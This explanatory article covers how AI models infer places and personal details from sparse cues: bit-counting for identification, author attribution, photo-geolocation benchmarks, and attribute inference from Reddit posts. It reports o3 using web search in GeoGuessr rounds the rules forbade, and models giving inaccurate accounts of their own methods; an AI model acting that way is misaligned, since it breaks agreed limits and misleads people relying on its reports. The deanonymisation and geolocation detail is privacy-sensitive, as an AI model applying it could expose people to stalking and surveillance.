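# What current AI models infer from sparse cues: places, people and private details

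## How much information does it take to pick out one place or one person?

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5.2 one unsigned peer review from the journal *Nature Sustainability* and asked who wrote it. The model named the right researcher without web access or a list of candidates. In its written explanation, it cited the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist's interpretation of how economic growth relates to happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax.

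Current AI models can often infer where a photographer stood from one photo, roughly how old a writer is from a few posts, and some of what a person typed from the sound of the keyboard. A *sparse cue* is a small input like these, from which someone infers something unstated. How remarkable the inference is depends on how much information the answer requires and how much of it the cue supplies. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, measures both amounts in bits.

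### Counting in bits

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities. A yes-or-no answer that splits the possibilities evenly provides one bit, so twenty such answers pick out one possibility from about a million. In general, picking one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits.

The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. Since 2³² is about 4.3 billion and 2³³ about 8.6 billion, singling out one person on Earth takes 33 bits. The Earth has 148.94 million square kilometres of land, according to the CIA World Factbook figure that IndexMundi reproduces, so it takes only 27 bits to narrow a location on land to roughly one square kilometre. Narrowing it to a plot 100 metres on a side, a hundredth of that area, takes another 6.6 bits.

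Both figures are upper limits, because they treat every person and every patch of ground as equally likely. Photographs cluster where people live and travel, so a guesser who knows this starts with less than 27 bits of uncertainty. Context narrows the search for an author too. Desai and colleagues also tested reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, which came from 3,342 reviewers. Picking one of 3,342 takes under 12 bits, so anyone who recognises the text as an ICML 2020 review and has the list of reviewers needs 21 fewer bits to name the writer than someone choosing from everyone on Earth. The *prior* is what an observer considers likely before seeing the cue, and a good prior can supply most of the information needed to identify a place or person.

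A fact that is true of a share p of the population supplies −log₂ p bits, so rarer facts supply more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calculated some examples from 2007 population figures. Knowing that someone lives in Moscow supplies 9.3 bits. Knowing that they live in a Beverly Hills ZIP code with 21,733 residents supplies 18.2 bits, and for a Louisville, Kentucky, ZIP code with 452 residents the figure is 23.8 bits.

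The two answers to a yes-or-no question can also reveal different amounts of information. Cook (2017), in *Quantifying the information content of personal data*, uses the example of tongue rolling, which three in four people can do. Learning that someone can do it gives 0.415 bits of information, while learning that they can't gives 2 bits. The average, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is called *entropy*, and here it is 0.81 bits. This average can mislead anyone worried about privacy, because a person with the unusual answer reveals more than twice that much.

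### When clues add up and when they overlap

Bits from independent facts add up. A birthday (day and month) gives 8.51 bits and gender gives 1, and since the two are independent, together they give 9.51. EFF combined a birthday with the small Louisville ZIP code and got 32.32 bits, just short of the 32.6 needed to identify one person in the world's 2007 population. Adding gender brought the total to 33.32, which is probably enough, though not certainly, because the ZIP code's 452 residents are not spread evenly over 365 birthdays. Some dates belong to one resident and others to three or four.

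Hayes (2014), a science writer, wrote that his sex, ZIP code and date of birth identify him at least as well as his name, which dozens of other people share. Rough arithmetic supports this. Cook estimates that a typical US ZIP code provides 15.4 bits of information; the day and month of birth add 8.5, the year about 6 and sex 1. The total is about 31 bits, more than the roughly 28 needed to single out one American.

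When facts overlap, together they give less information than the sum of what each gives alone. A star sign gives 3.58 bits to someone who knows nothing else about a person, but none to someone who already knows the birthday. To someone who knows only that the person was born in December, "Capricorn" still gives 1.63 bits, because about ten of the month's 31 days fall under that sign.

Two facts together can also give more information about a person than the sum of what each gives alone. Cook's *Toxic pairs, re-identification, and information theory* (2017) uses nationality and religion as an example. Nationality alone gives 5.26 bits on average, and neither fact by itself identifies many people, but a religion that is common worldwide may be almost absent from one country. Suppose one person in 100 holds a certain nationality and one in 10 follows a certain religion. If the two were independent,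 one person in 1,000 would have both, and the pair would give about 10 bits. If only one person in a million has both, the pair gives about 20 bits. This happens for people with unusual combinations, but averaged over everyone, two facts never give more information than the sum of their separate averages.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan named his blog "33 Bits of Entropy" after the 33-bit figure, as Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Those Prying Eyes* recounts, and a member of the US Congress repeated the figure in an op-ed about online tracking. ITIF's *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from a Washington technology think tank, called it one of the most misused "facts" in the privacy debate, because people cited it to argue that virtually all information is personally identifying. The complaint has some merit, since 33 bits of arbitrary data, about four typed characters, identify nobody. The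 bits have to be about the person and independent of one another, and somebody has to have a record or memory that ties those traits to a name.

Counting bits is good for estimating orders of magnitude but too coarse to forecast how many people a given method would expose. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2024), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, built a two-parameter model that uses the share of people a technique identifies correctly in a small experiment to forecast the share in a large population. The model closely fitted 476 curves showing how this share changes with population size, and did far better than rules of thumb based on entropy.

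### Bayes' rule and a roadside photo

Most cues do not rule possibilities out cleanly. They make some likelier and others less likely, and the rule for that is Bayes' theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a version in odds, where odds of 4 to 1 mean a probability of 80%:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the cue if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Arbital's tutorial *Bayes' rule* uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition, so each factor of two in the ratio adds one bit of evidence.

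As an example, we can test the hypothesis that a photo of a road shows Thailand. The figures below are illustrative, though a quarter is close to the real share of the world's roads where traffic keeps left.

| Clue | Chance if Thailand | Chance if elsewhere | Likelihood ratio | Bits | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (prior) | – | – | – | −6.6 | 1 : 99 |
| Traffic keeps left | 100% | 25% | 4 | +2.0 | 4 : 99 |
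| Sign in a looped, Thai-looking script | 80% | 1% | 80 | +6.3 | 320 : 99 |
| Humid tropical vegetation | 60% | 15% | 4 | +2.0 | 1,280 : 99 |

Together, the clues bring the odds to about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%, which no single clue would do alone. With the same prior, the script by itself would leave the hypothesis slightly less likely than not.

The table multiplies the ratios as though the clues were independent, but they aren't. The places most easily confused with Thailand by their script are Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar, which are also humid and tropical, so the vegetation adds almost nothing once the script is known. The side of the road adds more than the table suggests, because Thailand drives on the left and all three of those neighbours drive on the right. A good guesser has to know which clues tend to occur together as well as how informative each one is.

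Knowing for certain that the place is in Thailand supplies only about 8 of the 27 bits needed, because the country covers about half a million square kilometres. The other 19 have to come from finer details, such as a phone number on a shopfront or the shape of a hill.

How much information a clue supplies also depends on what the viewer already knows. A viewer who cannot tell Thai letters from Khmer ones gets only weak evidence for a region from a sign in either script, while one who can read the district name on it may need no other clue.

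### Base rates and scores

A low prior can also outweigh a strong cue. Arbital's example is an HIV screening test for blood donors in a population where the *base rate*, the share of donors who have the virus, is about one in 100,000. The test flags 99.7% of infected donors and clears 99.8% of the rest, which makes a likelihood ratio of about 500 to 1. Among 10 million donors, however, only 100 are infected, and the test mistakenly flags about 20,000 healthy ones. A donor who tests positive therefore has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of being infected. The base-rate fallacy is to confuse how strongly a result supports a hypothesis with how probable the hypothesis then is.

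Researchers score inferences in several ways, and this one test looks superb or dreadful depending on the score:

- *Recall* is the share of the findable targets that a method correctly finds. Here it is 99.7%.
- *Precision* is the share of the answers given that are right. Counting each positive result as an answer, it is about 0.5%.
- *AUC* is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfection 1. The HIV test gets 0.9975.

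AUC does not depend on the base rate, so nearly every alarm can be false even when the AUC is high. Searching for one author among millions of people raises the same problem as the blood test, so a claim about it should include a precision figure, or at least the number of people searched.

A method can trade recall for precision by withholding its doubtful answers. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 named the right author for 27% of recently published texts. In the quarter of its answers where its stated confidence was 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Someone who used only those answers would still correctly attribute about 22% of all the texts. For a person hoping to stay anonymous, the 87% precision on those answers may matter more than the overall accuracy.

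### Where a model's prior comes from

A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by adjustable connections. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A vision-language model also takes images as input. All of Anthropic's current models accept images, according to the company's *Models overview*.

The first and largest phase of training is *pretraining*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers gather and filter an immense number of examples from across the internet, and the model then works through billions or trillions of them over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, the task is to predict what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the network's connections. A network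 that has stored the fact that Thailand drives on the left can better predict text about Thai roads, so training pushes it towards storing that fact without anyone supplying a list of such countries. Pictures on the web tend to come with captions and surrounding text, so a model can learn both what a Thai road sign looks like and what people call it.

In terms of Bayes' rule, pretraining supplies both the prior and a sense of how likely each cue is under each hypothesis. This describes what the model needs to know to guess well, but it is not evidence that the network performs the multiplication in the table.

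In post-training, which comes next, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward it for desirable outputs. Many models learn in this phase to write out intermediate steps before answering, and the *reasoning effort* setting controls how much of this they do. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists levels from "low", at which Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, to "max", which puts no constraint on its depth. More effort gives a model more room to notice and weigh clues, or to recall something it learned only weakly, but without a search tool it adds no new facts about the world. Desai and colleagues ran each model at its default, which was "high" for Fable 5.2 and "medium" for the related Claude Opus 5.5, so the setting may explain some of the gap between those two.

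A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date its pretraining data ends. For Anthropic's current models it is June 2026. The date matters to testers because a model may have seen an older text together with its answer, and a correct reply would then show only memory. Using texts from after the cutoff mostly removes this problem, but Desai and colleagues point out that the cutoff generally doesn't cover post-training, so only texts published after a model's release are completely safe. They gathered their recent texts from after 22 September 2026, the day Opus 5.5 came out. Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after they finished, so for that model the texts are newer than the cutoff but older than the release.

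Even when a text is new, however, the model may have read a lot of its author's earlier writing, and people disagree about what that means. Some think cases like the unsigned review show a capable mind extracting far more from a small observation than anyone expects. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, whom Claude 4.8 recognised from the first 1,000 words of a draft, expects models to identify increasingly obscure writers from increasingly short samples. Others reply that the model relies on a vast stock of data gathered beforehand as well as the small observation, which fits the finding by Desai and colleagues that accuracy rises with how much of a writer's work a model has plausibly seen. Both sides can accept the arithmetic of bits, but they disagree about how much of the information the model works out from the cue and how much it already had from training.

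## Can a model tell where a photo was taken?

AI models can tell where many outdoor photos were taken. The best models now place half of a large sample of Flickr photos within about 40 km of where they were taken, and nearly a quarter within one kilometre, using only the picture. They do much worse with rooms, close-ups and ordinary suburbs, and many of them are as confident when wrong as when right. Investigators and fact-checkers call the task *geolocation*, and have long done it by eye, comparing the buildings, roads and hills in a picture with maps and satellite images.

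### Three ways to get from a picture to a place

One way to build a model that locates photos is to divide the Earth's surface into *geocells*, small where photos are plentiful and large where they are scarce, and train a neural network on pictures with known coordinates. For a new photo, the network assigns a probability to each cell and returns the centre of the most likely one. Google's PlaNet (2016) used this method, with about 26,000 cells and 91 million training photos. On 2.3 million test photos from Flickr, it got the city right about 10% of the time and the country right about 28% of the time.

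The size of the cells limits the precision, and the basic method penalises a guess in the next cell as heavily as one on another continent. PIGEON (2023), from a team at Stanford, drew its cells along administrative borders and gave partial credit in training for near misses. The team tested it on GeoGuessr, an online game where players start at a random spot in Google Street View and mark its location on a map. PIGEON placed about 40% of its guesses within 25 km of the true location, and won all six games against Trevor Rainbolt, one of the best-known players.

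Retrieval systems instead compare the new photo with a large collection of geotagged pictures. The system converts each image into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar lists, then finds the closest matches and gives their coordinates as the answer. Researchers tried this in 2008 with about 6 million Flickr photos. The answer can be accurate to within metres if the collection holds another picture of the same building. Otherwise, the system may pick a similar street in another country. Google Lens does much the same by searching the web for matching images, but the user has to find the location in the results.

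A general vision-language model converts patches of the image into the same kind of internal numbers that it uses for words, then writes an answer, without using a grid of cells or searching a photo collection. It needs no special training for this because its pretraining data includes captioned pictures. A reasoning model can also list the clues, compare candidate regions and revise its first guess, but the clues it lists may not be the ones that produced the answer. *GeoRC* (Talreja, 2026) found that leading models rival experts at naming the location but not at giving reasoning that others can check.

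Web search and maps change the task by adding facts that were not in the picture or, perhaps, in the model's training, while zooming and cropping only get more out of the same picture. In *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) compared how several chatbots handled a photo of a seafront in southern Chile. ChatGPT picked out the pier, searched, and found a government decree that mentioned a pier, promenade and boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. Google's Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong, moist wind crosses mountains near a coast.

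The fact-checkers thought searching was faster when a picture contained something distinctive and man-made. But if the first candidate location is wrong, searching tends to turn up more and more support for it. They also warned against trusting a model's account of its methods without checking it. After the test, ChatGPT said it had not actually matched the terrain in Google Earth.

### Three cases from April 2025

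AI photo geolocation drew public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that could zoom and crop images as it worked. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave it a photo of a beach under a grey sky, and it identified the exact place, Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. The clues listed in its explanation included tan sand, medium surf and the overcast Californian winter, which would fit many beaches. Commenters suspected that o3 had cheated by reading the image's hidden metadata (EXIF, which often includes GPS coordinates), recalling from earlier chats where Piper lived, or tracing her internet address.

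In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to rule out these explanations. Apart from one Street View image, he used his own old photos, which were not online. He re-saved screenshots of the pictures to strip the metadata, and mirrored every picture to make it harder to match with Street View. Only one came from within a thousand miles of where he was, so his address and past chats could not help much. The last two rows give approximate straight-line distances between the two places.

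| Picture | True location | o3's guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, featureless plain (Street View) | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | Llano Estacado; when pressed, a point west of Muleshoe, Texas | Right region, about 180 km off |
| Rocks with the flag of an invented country | Kala Pattar, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, Nepal, give or take 8 km | Right |
| Student's dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, offered as a typical example | Wrong, though it dated the photo correctly to 2000–2007 |
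| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest; then England, then Wisconsin | Wrong |
| Close-up of brown water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi; the Mekong came fourth | 1,800 km off |
| House with the same lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota | 850 km off |

A model that has learned where people take pictures starts with a good prior for the rocks, even though they look like the hardest of the six to place. Few places combine high, bare rubble with a visitor who wants to plant a flag, and Kala Pattar is a standard viewpoint for trekkers heading towards Everest. o3 got the house wrong, although that photo had far more detail, because its details recur all over the American Midwest. When Alexander looked up the street o3 had named, he found it uncannily like his old neighbourhood. o3 was also fairly confident in its guess, putting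 about 70% on the Minneapolis–St Paul area and only 10% on Michigan or Ontario.

Alexander was right to worry about ChatGPT's memory feature. One user tested a photo of a riverbank with the feature off and on. The model suggested New England or the Mid-Atlantic states without memory, and Massachusetts or southern New Hampshire with it. The photo was taken in southern New Hampshire.

Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, tested whether o3 relies on image metadata by playing five rounds against it with false GPS coordinates in the files. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that o3 got all five countries right and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the right spot. When Patterson reminded o3 to read the coordinates, it replied that they pointed to Bangkok, "obviously nowhere near the Andean coffee-zone scene in the photo", as quoted by the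 developer Simon Willison. Patterson was closer in three of the five rounds, but o3 won its two by enough to finish ahead, 23,179 points to 22,054, according to HackSignal's *AI Triumphs Over GeoGuessr Master in Landmark Visual Analysis Challenge*.

o3 searched the web in two of the rounds, which GeoGuessr's rules forbid. In the Austrian round, it read a taxi firm's web address on a car window and found the town on the firm's site. When Patterson reran both rounds without search, o3's guesses were nearly identical. His one clear advantage was speed. He usually took under two minutes, while o3 often took more than four. The two were too close for five rounds to show which was better. Alexander also thought the pictures were too easy, since about half of them showed a place name.

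### Were these just the lucky ones?

A few famous successes show what a model can do but not how often it does it, because people share the guesses that amaze them. Less selective trials had more mixed results. heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* reported that o4-mini, a smaller model related to o3, recognised a striking mountain lake at once but got its coordinates slightly wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a reader suggested that o3 is just good at tourist spots. Alexander thought his poor photo of Mount Olympus fitted that theory, since Olympus was only o3's third guess and he considered Fuji and Everest more touristy.

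Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, ran o3 on 200 photos from three public image sites. Half of its guesses fell within 83 km of the true location, and 58 of the 200 within 25 km. Its guess for Piper's beach photo was therefore more accurate than usual, but its usual accuracy was still very good. The long instructions that Piper had built up, and that Alexander also used, did not help. The median error was 102 km with them, compared with 83 km without. Piper had refined them by asking o3 what would have prevented each mistake, and Goedecke points out that models readily invent such explanations.

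His photos were public, so some of them may have been in o3's training data. He doubts this mattered much, because a model that had memorized the locations should have scored higher. He also found that two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, did worse than o3, with median errors of 163 and 157 km.

### Bellingcat's holiday photos

Bellingcat, a group of investigators who work from public sources, has tested models on its own pictures. In its first test, in 2023, it found the OpenAI and Google chatbots unreliable. In June 2025 it tested 20 models on 25 unpublished holiday photos from every continent, some with signs or recognisable buildings and some of remote countryside. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens and the rest did worse.

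The ChatGPT models did best in cities. According to the newsletter post *Saturday OSINT Special!*, Claude and Gemini often identified only the continent, and rural scenes were difficult for all the models. But o4-mini placed one scene in the foothills of the Jura near Zürich, which no other model managed.

Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models in August 2025 (GIJN, *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*). It dropped five photos it had published since the first test, and scored each answer from 0, for no attempt at a location, to 10, for a correct neighbourhood, trail or landmark. Google's AI Mode, a search product built on a version of Gemini 2.5, came first, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. This suggests that the search system around a model can matter as much as the model.

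Surprisingly, OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-5, did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the winner in June. In a photo of a city street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high had identified the street, but GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode named the wrong country. The testers also tried GPT-5 Pro, which costs €200 a month, on the five hardest pictures, and it did no better than the older model.

One photo showed a hotel on the Dutch coast at Noordwijk, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most older models recognised the Netherlands but chose Scheveningen, a resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro chose a beach in France. Only AI Mode identified Noordwijk. Most of the models invented something during the test, and even AI Mode was sometimes confidently wrong.

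### A claim of near-superhuman skill

A year later the models were much better. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published on 10 September 2026, Anthropic said that the best language models were "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The company tested its own models and the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 6,000 Flickr photos with accurate location tags. The models were not given the tags or other metadata, and they had no search or other tools. Anthropic balanced the sample by continent and removed pictures that nobody could place, such as drawings and extreme close-ups.

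For a human comparison it borrowed figures from GeoGuessr, which the Stanford team behind PIGEON had collected from 458 competitive matches.

| Model or player group | Pictures | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Flickr | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flickr | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01%) | Street View | 151 km | – |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | Street View | 174 km | – |
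| Claude Opus 5 | Flickr | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Flickr | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Flickr | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | Street View | 1,714 km | – |

The numbers for the models are solid, but the word "superhuman" is less well supported because nobody gave the human players these photos. The models' task was easier in that Flickr users photograph sights and city centres, whereas GeoGuessr can drop a player on any empty road that Google's cars have driven down. But the players could turn around and move along the road, while the models had a single still image. Nobody knows how far these differences cancel out, and a fair comparison would need expert players to attempt the same 6,000 pictures.

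The Flickr collection has been public for years, so some of its photos may have been in the models' training data. Memorization is less of a concern, though, because Anthropic got a similar spread of results with photos from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Anthropic attributed the improvement from Opus to Mythos to better visual perception and broader knowledge of the world. For example, Mythos 5 correctly located a photo of a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 both considered a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand, but Sonnet settled on Wellington and Opus on Melbourne, in Australia.

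A median error of 37 km is far too large to identify an address. Locating a photo to within 37 km supplies about 15 of the 27 bits needed to pick out one square kilometre of the Earth's land.

Bellingcat tested the claim in October 2026. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) used 52 photos that had never been online, made them harder to locate than before, and required one pair of coordinates for each. The systems tested included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Mistral and Moonshot, a commercial service called GeoSeer, and GeoCLIP, which matches pictures to coordinates instead of writing text.

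Bellingcat scored the answers in two ways. The first used GeoGuessr's formula, which the Stanford team reconstructed. It starts at 5,000 points and falls slowly with distance. A guess 200 km out still gets about 4,370 points, and a guess 5 km out (4,983) scores almost the same as one 500 metres out (4,998). This is fine for a game but useless to an investigator who needs the right street, so Bellingcat added a logarithmic score from 0 to 100, on which cutting the error from 5 km to 500 metres adds as many points as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

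Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km of where they were taken, and several models placed at least ten of the 52 (19%) within one kilometre. That share is close to what Anthropic measured, and the models cannot have seen these pictures before. No model came close to finding the exact spot every time, so Postma and Ramalho want a person to check every answer, especially in military use, where picking the wrong building can get people killed.

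The models almost always gave precise coordinates, even when they were wrong. GeoSeer refused four photos and Mistral Large 4 refused one, Kimi K2.6 gave no coordinates for one, and Gemini 4 Argon timed out on another.

澎湃新闻 ran its smaller test in November, with ten private photos from ten countries. ChatGPT, running on GPT-6, had a median error of 390 metres, against 259 km for the free version of Gemini and 420 km for DeepSeek. Unlike Anthropic's, these chatbots could search. But the median barely reflects the worst guesses. ChatGPT placed six photos within a kilometre and a seventh within 25 km, so its other three guesses could have been anywhere on Earth without changing its median much. On total points it finished behind GeoSeer and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which were less exact but more consistent. The testers ran each photo once and cautioned against ranking the models on the result.

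### What happens when the user supplies a hint

All these tests gave the model only a picture. Real users often add a true but vague remark, such as "I took this near the station". In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how such remarks affected five models. They chose street-level pictures of 109 places in 30 cities popular with tourists, avoiding the most famous landmarks, and told the model that the user had taken the photo near a real spot 0.5 to 6 km away.

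In about a quarter of cases, the model repeated the hint as its answer. It did so about as often for a place that hardly anybody uses to give directions as for one that everybody uses, and almost as often for a distant place as for a near one. Errors grew with the hint's distance, although the models could not have known that distance from the name alone. The typical error was 2.8 times as large when the hint was 6 km away as when it was 0.5 km away.

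How much the models corrected an inaccurate hint depended on the picture. At 65 of the places, they usually missed by more than a kilometre without a hint. When they were given a hint up to 3 km off at these places, their median answer was exactly as far from the true location as the hint was, as if they had not seen the picture. At the other 44, where they could mostly recognise the scene, they largely corrected the hint. However, Gemini 3.6 Flash was about eight percentage points less accurate at those 44 places with a nearby hint than without one.

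Warning the models that the user might be mistaken made them repeat the hint less often at all the places. It improved their accuracy by four points at the recognisable places, with no measurable improvement at the others. Making the models fill in a checklist of visual evidence didn't help with either group. If a model can't get anything from the picture, it has nothing better to use than the hint, however carefully it reasons.

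In a second experiment, Zhang and Wang named a place and asked whether the photo was taken within 150 metres of it. A delivery company might ask this to check a driver's drop-off. When the correct answer was no, the named place was between 150 metres and 6 km from where the photo was taken.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of those false acceptances stated at 80% confidence or more |
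|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |

When the false place was only 150 to 300 metres away, the models could barely tell it from the true one. Their pooled result converts to an AUC of about 0.59 at that distance, where 0.5 is guessing, and about 0.80 for places 3 to 6 km away. The models did use the photos. When Zhang and Wang swapped in a photo from another continent, acceptances fell to 5%, and when they used a plain grey image, acceptances fell to zero.

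Across the five models, 84% of the false acceptances came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. A company therefore could not filter out the mistakes by discarding low-confidence answers, except with Opus 5, which rarely stated high confidence when it accepted a false claim. But Opus 5 was also so cautious that it rejected more than half of the true claims. None of the five is a current flagship, so newer models may do better. The test also covered only dense, walkable, much-visited cities, and nobody has repeated it in the countryside or in car-dependent suburbs.

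### Photos that defeat the models

Indoor scenes are hard to locate because mass-produced furniture looks the same in California and Ohio. Close-ups of grass or water contain too little information for anyone to locate them. Suburbs and rural roads are full of detail, but the same details turn up in many other places.

Some of the failures come from the models' bias towards famous places. They mistook Noordwijk for the better-known Scheveningen, and the Cape Town pub for its better-known namesake in New Zealand. Zhang and Wang began their project after a chatbot, shown a photo one of them had taken, named a more famous building a few hundred metres away. Such errors are to be expected from models that learned geography from the web, where famous places appear far more often. The models should therefore do worse in parts of the world that people rarely photograph, but these tests contain too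 few such pictures to show by how much.

People are not good at predicting which pictures a model will miss. The fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 rated their ten photos for difficulty beforehand. They rated a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a legible bus-stop sign, as the easiest, but Gemini placed it in Japan. The six tools did best on a photo from Spain that the fact-checkers had rated as moderately difficult, and all six placed it to within a kilometre.

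The photos people post tend to be easy for models to locate. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images and found that they did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling social media posts. People usually photograph the distinctive parts of a place, such as a café terrace or a viewpoint, rather than the ordinary road leading to it.

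The campaign group Privacy International took up this research in *Nowhere to Hide?*, which it published in February 2026 with researchers from three universities and funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The report warns that most people do not know that a chatbot can locate their photos even after they have removed the GPS data. The dangers it lists include covert surveillance, discriminatory policing, threats against women, and companies selling the locations they infer. It also finds gaps in the law over who is accountable when a model reveals a location.

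The accuracy needed to misuse a location estimate depends on what the person searching already knows. An estimate that is off by 25 km does not reveal a street address, but an abusive former partner can still use it to learn which city someone has moved to.

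## What can a model infer about a writer's life from ordinary posts?

A remark about traffic can reveal the writer's city. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit comment about a "nasty intersection" on the writer's commute, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, placed the writer in Melbourne.

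Nearly all of the information is in the words "hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver turning right pulls over to the left and waits for the lights to change. Melbourne uses the manoeuvre to keep cars off its tram tracks, so a reader who knows the term can put most of their probability on that city. Without that knowledge, a reader learns only that the writer drives to work. The word "commute" also makes it unlikely that the writer is a tourist. About five million people live in Melbourne, so knowing the city supplies nearly 11 of the 33 bits needed to identify the writer.

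*Attribute inference* means inferring a personal fact that the writer did not state, such as age or home town. Many clues are ordinary memories. Someone who watched the 1969 moon landing in first grade was born around 1963. Someone in Switzerland who had to do "RS" between school and university is almost certainly a man, because RS is the army's recruit school and only men have to serve. A profile built from such facts makes the writer easier to identify, though it doesn't reveal their name.

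### Eight facts about 520 Reddit users

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 random Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from forums where people were likely to mention personal matters. Two team members read every profile and recorded whichever of eight attributes they could infer, along with how certain they were. Unlike the models, they could search the web and see which forum each comment came from. GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that matched the human label 85% of the time and one of its first three guesses matching 95% of the time.

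The labelling took people 112 hours. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes with eight copies running at once, about 240 times faster. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost about $2,250, roughly 100 times the $20 spent on GPT-4.

The 85% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users themselves. It covers only the 1,066 labels that the readers were fairly sure of, out of a possible 4,160 (eight for each profile). Careful readers could find about two of the eight facts per person, and GPT-4 reproduced most of those.

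Some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes were probably due to doubtful labels. A second person labelled about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of 246 attributes. GPT-4's first guess was right for 93% of those 222. Memorization is unlikely to explain the results. Staab and colleagues gave several models the openings of 720 of the longer comments, and the models could continue almost none of them, apart from text such as well-known jokes and web addresses.

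GPT-4 also correctly identified the sex of 90% of 1,900 Twitter users from 100 tweets each. The users were evenly split between men and women, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The best specialised program in a 2018 competition scored 82% on a similar set.

### Rooms, belongings and the hard attributes

Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with photos from Reddit, mostly of rooms and belongings, in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*. In one photo, a Green Bay Packers logo on a dorm-room wall suggested that the occupant came from Wisconsin. The team again labelled the photos by hand and dropped any label that the poster's recent comments contradicted. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, got 78% of the labels right. Its accuracy was still 76% for photos that showed no part of a person.

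| Attribute | GPT-4, from comments | GPT-4V, from photos |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | – |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 69.2% |
| Where the person lives | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Income | 62.5% | 46.3% |

The percentages are not comparable from row to row, because sex has only two possible answers and a home could be anywhere. The photo test also counted the right country as a correct answer for home. When the label named a city or state, GPT-4V got it right only 58% of the time.

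Income was the hardest attribute to infer in both tests. People with very different incomes buy the same sofa and complain about the same rent. The figure for comments is also the least reliable in the table, because it is based on only 40 labels. Many of the wrong guesses were close, such as "low income" for someone with no income, and allowing a second guess raised the score to 87%.

### Longer histories and better labels

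Much of the research from 2026 still uses models from 2024, so it is better evidence about new kinds of data than about how much accuracy has improved. In the Reddit test, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 was 51% accurate and the largest was 66% accurate. Today's models are far more capable than either.

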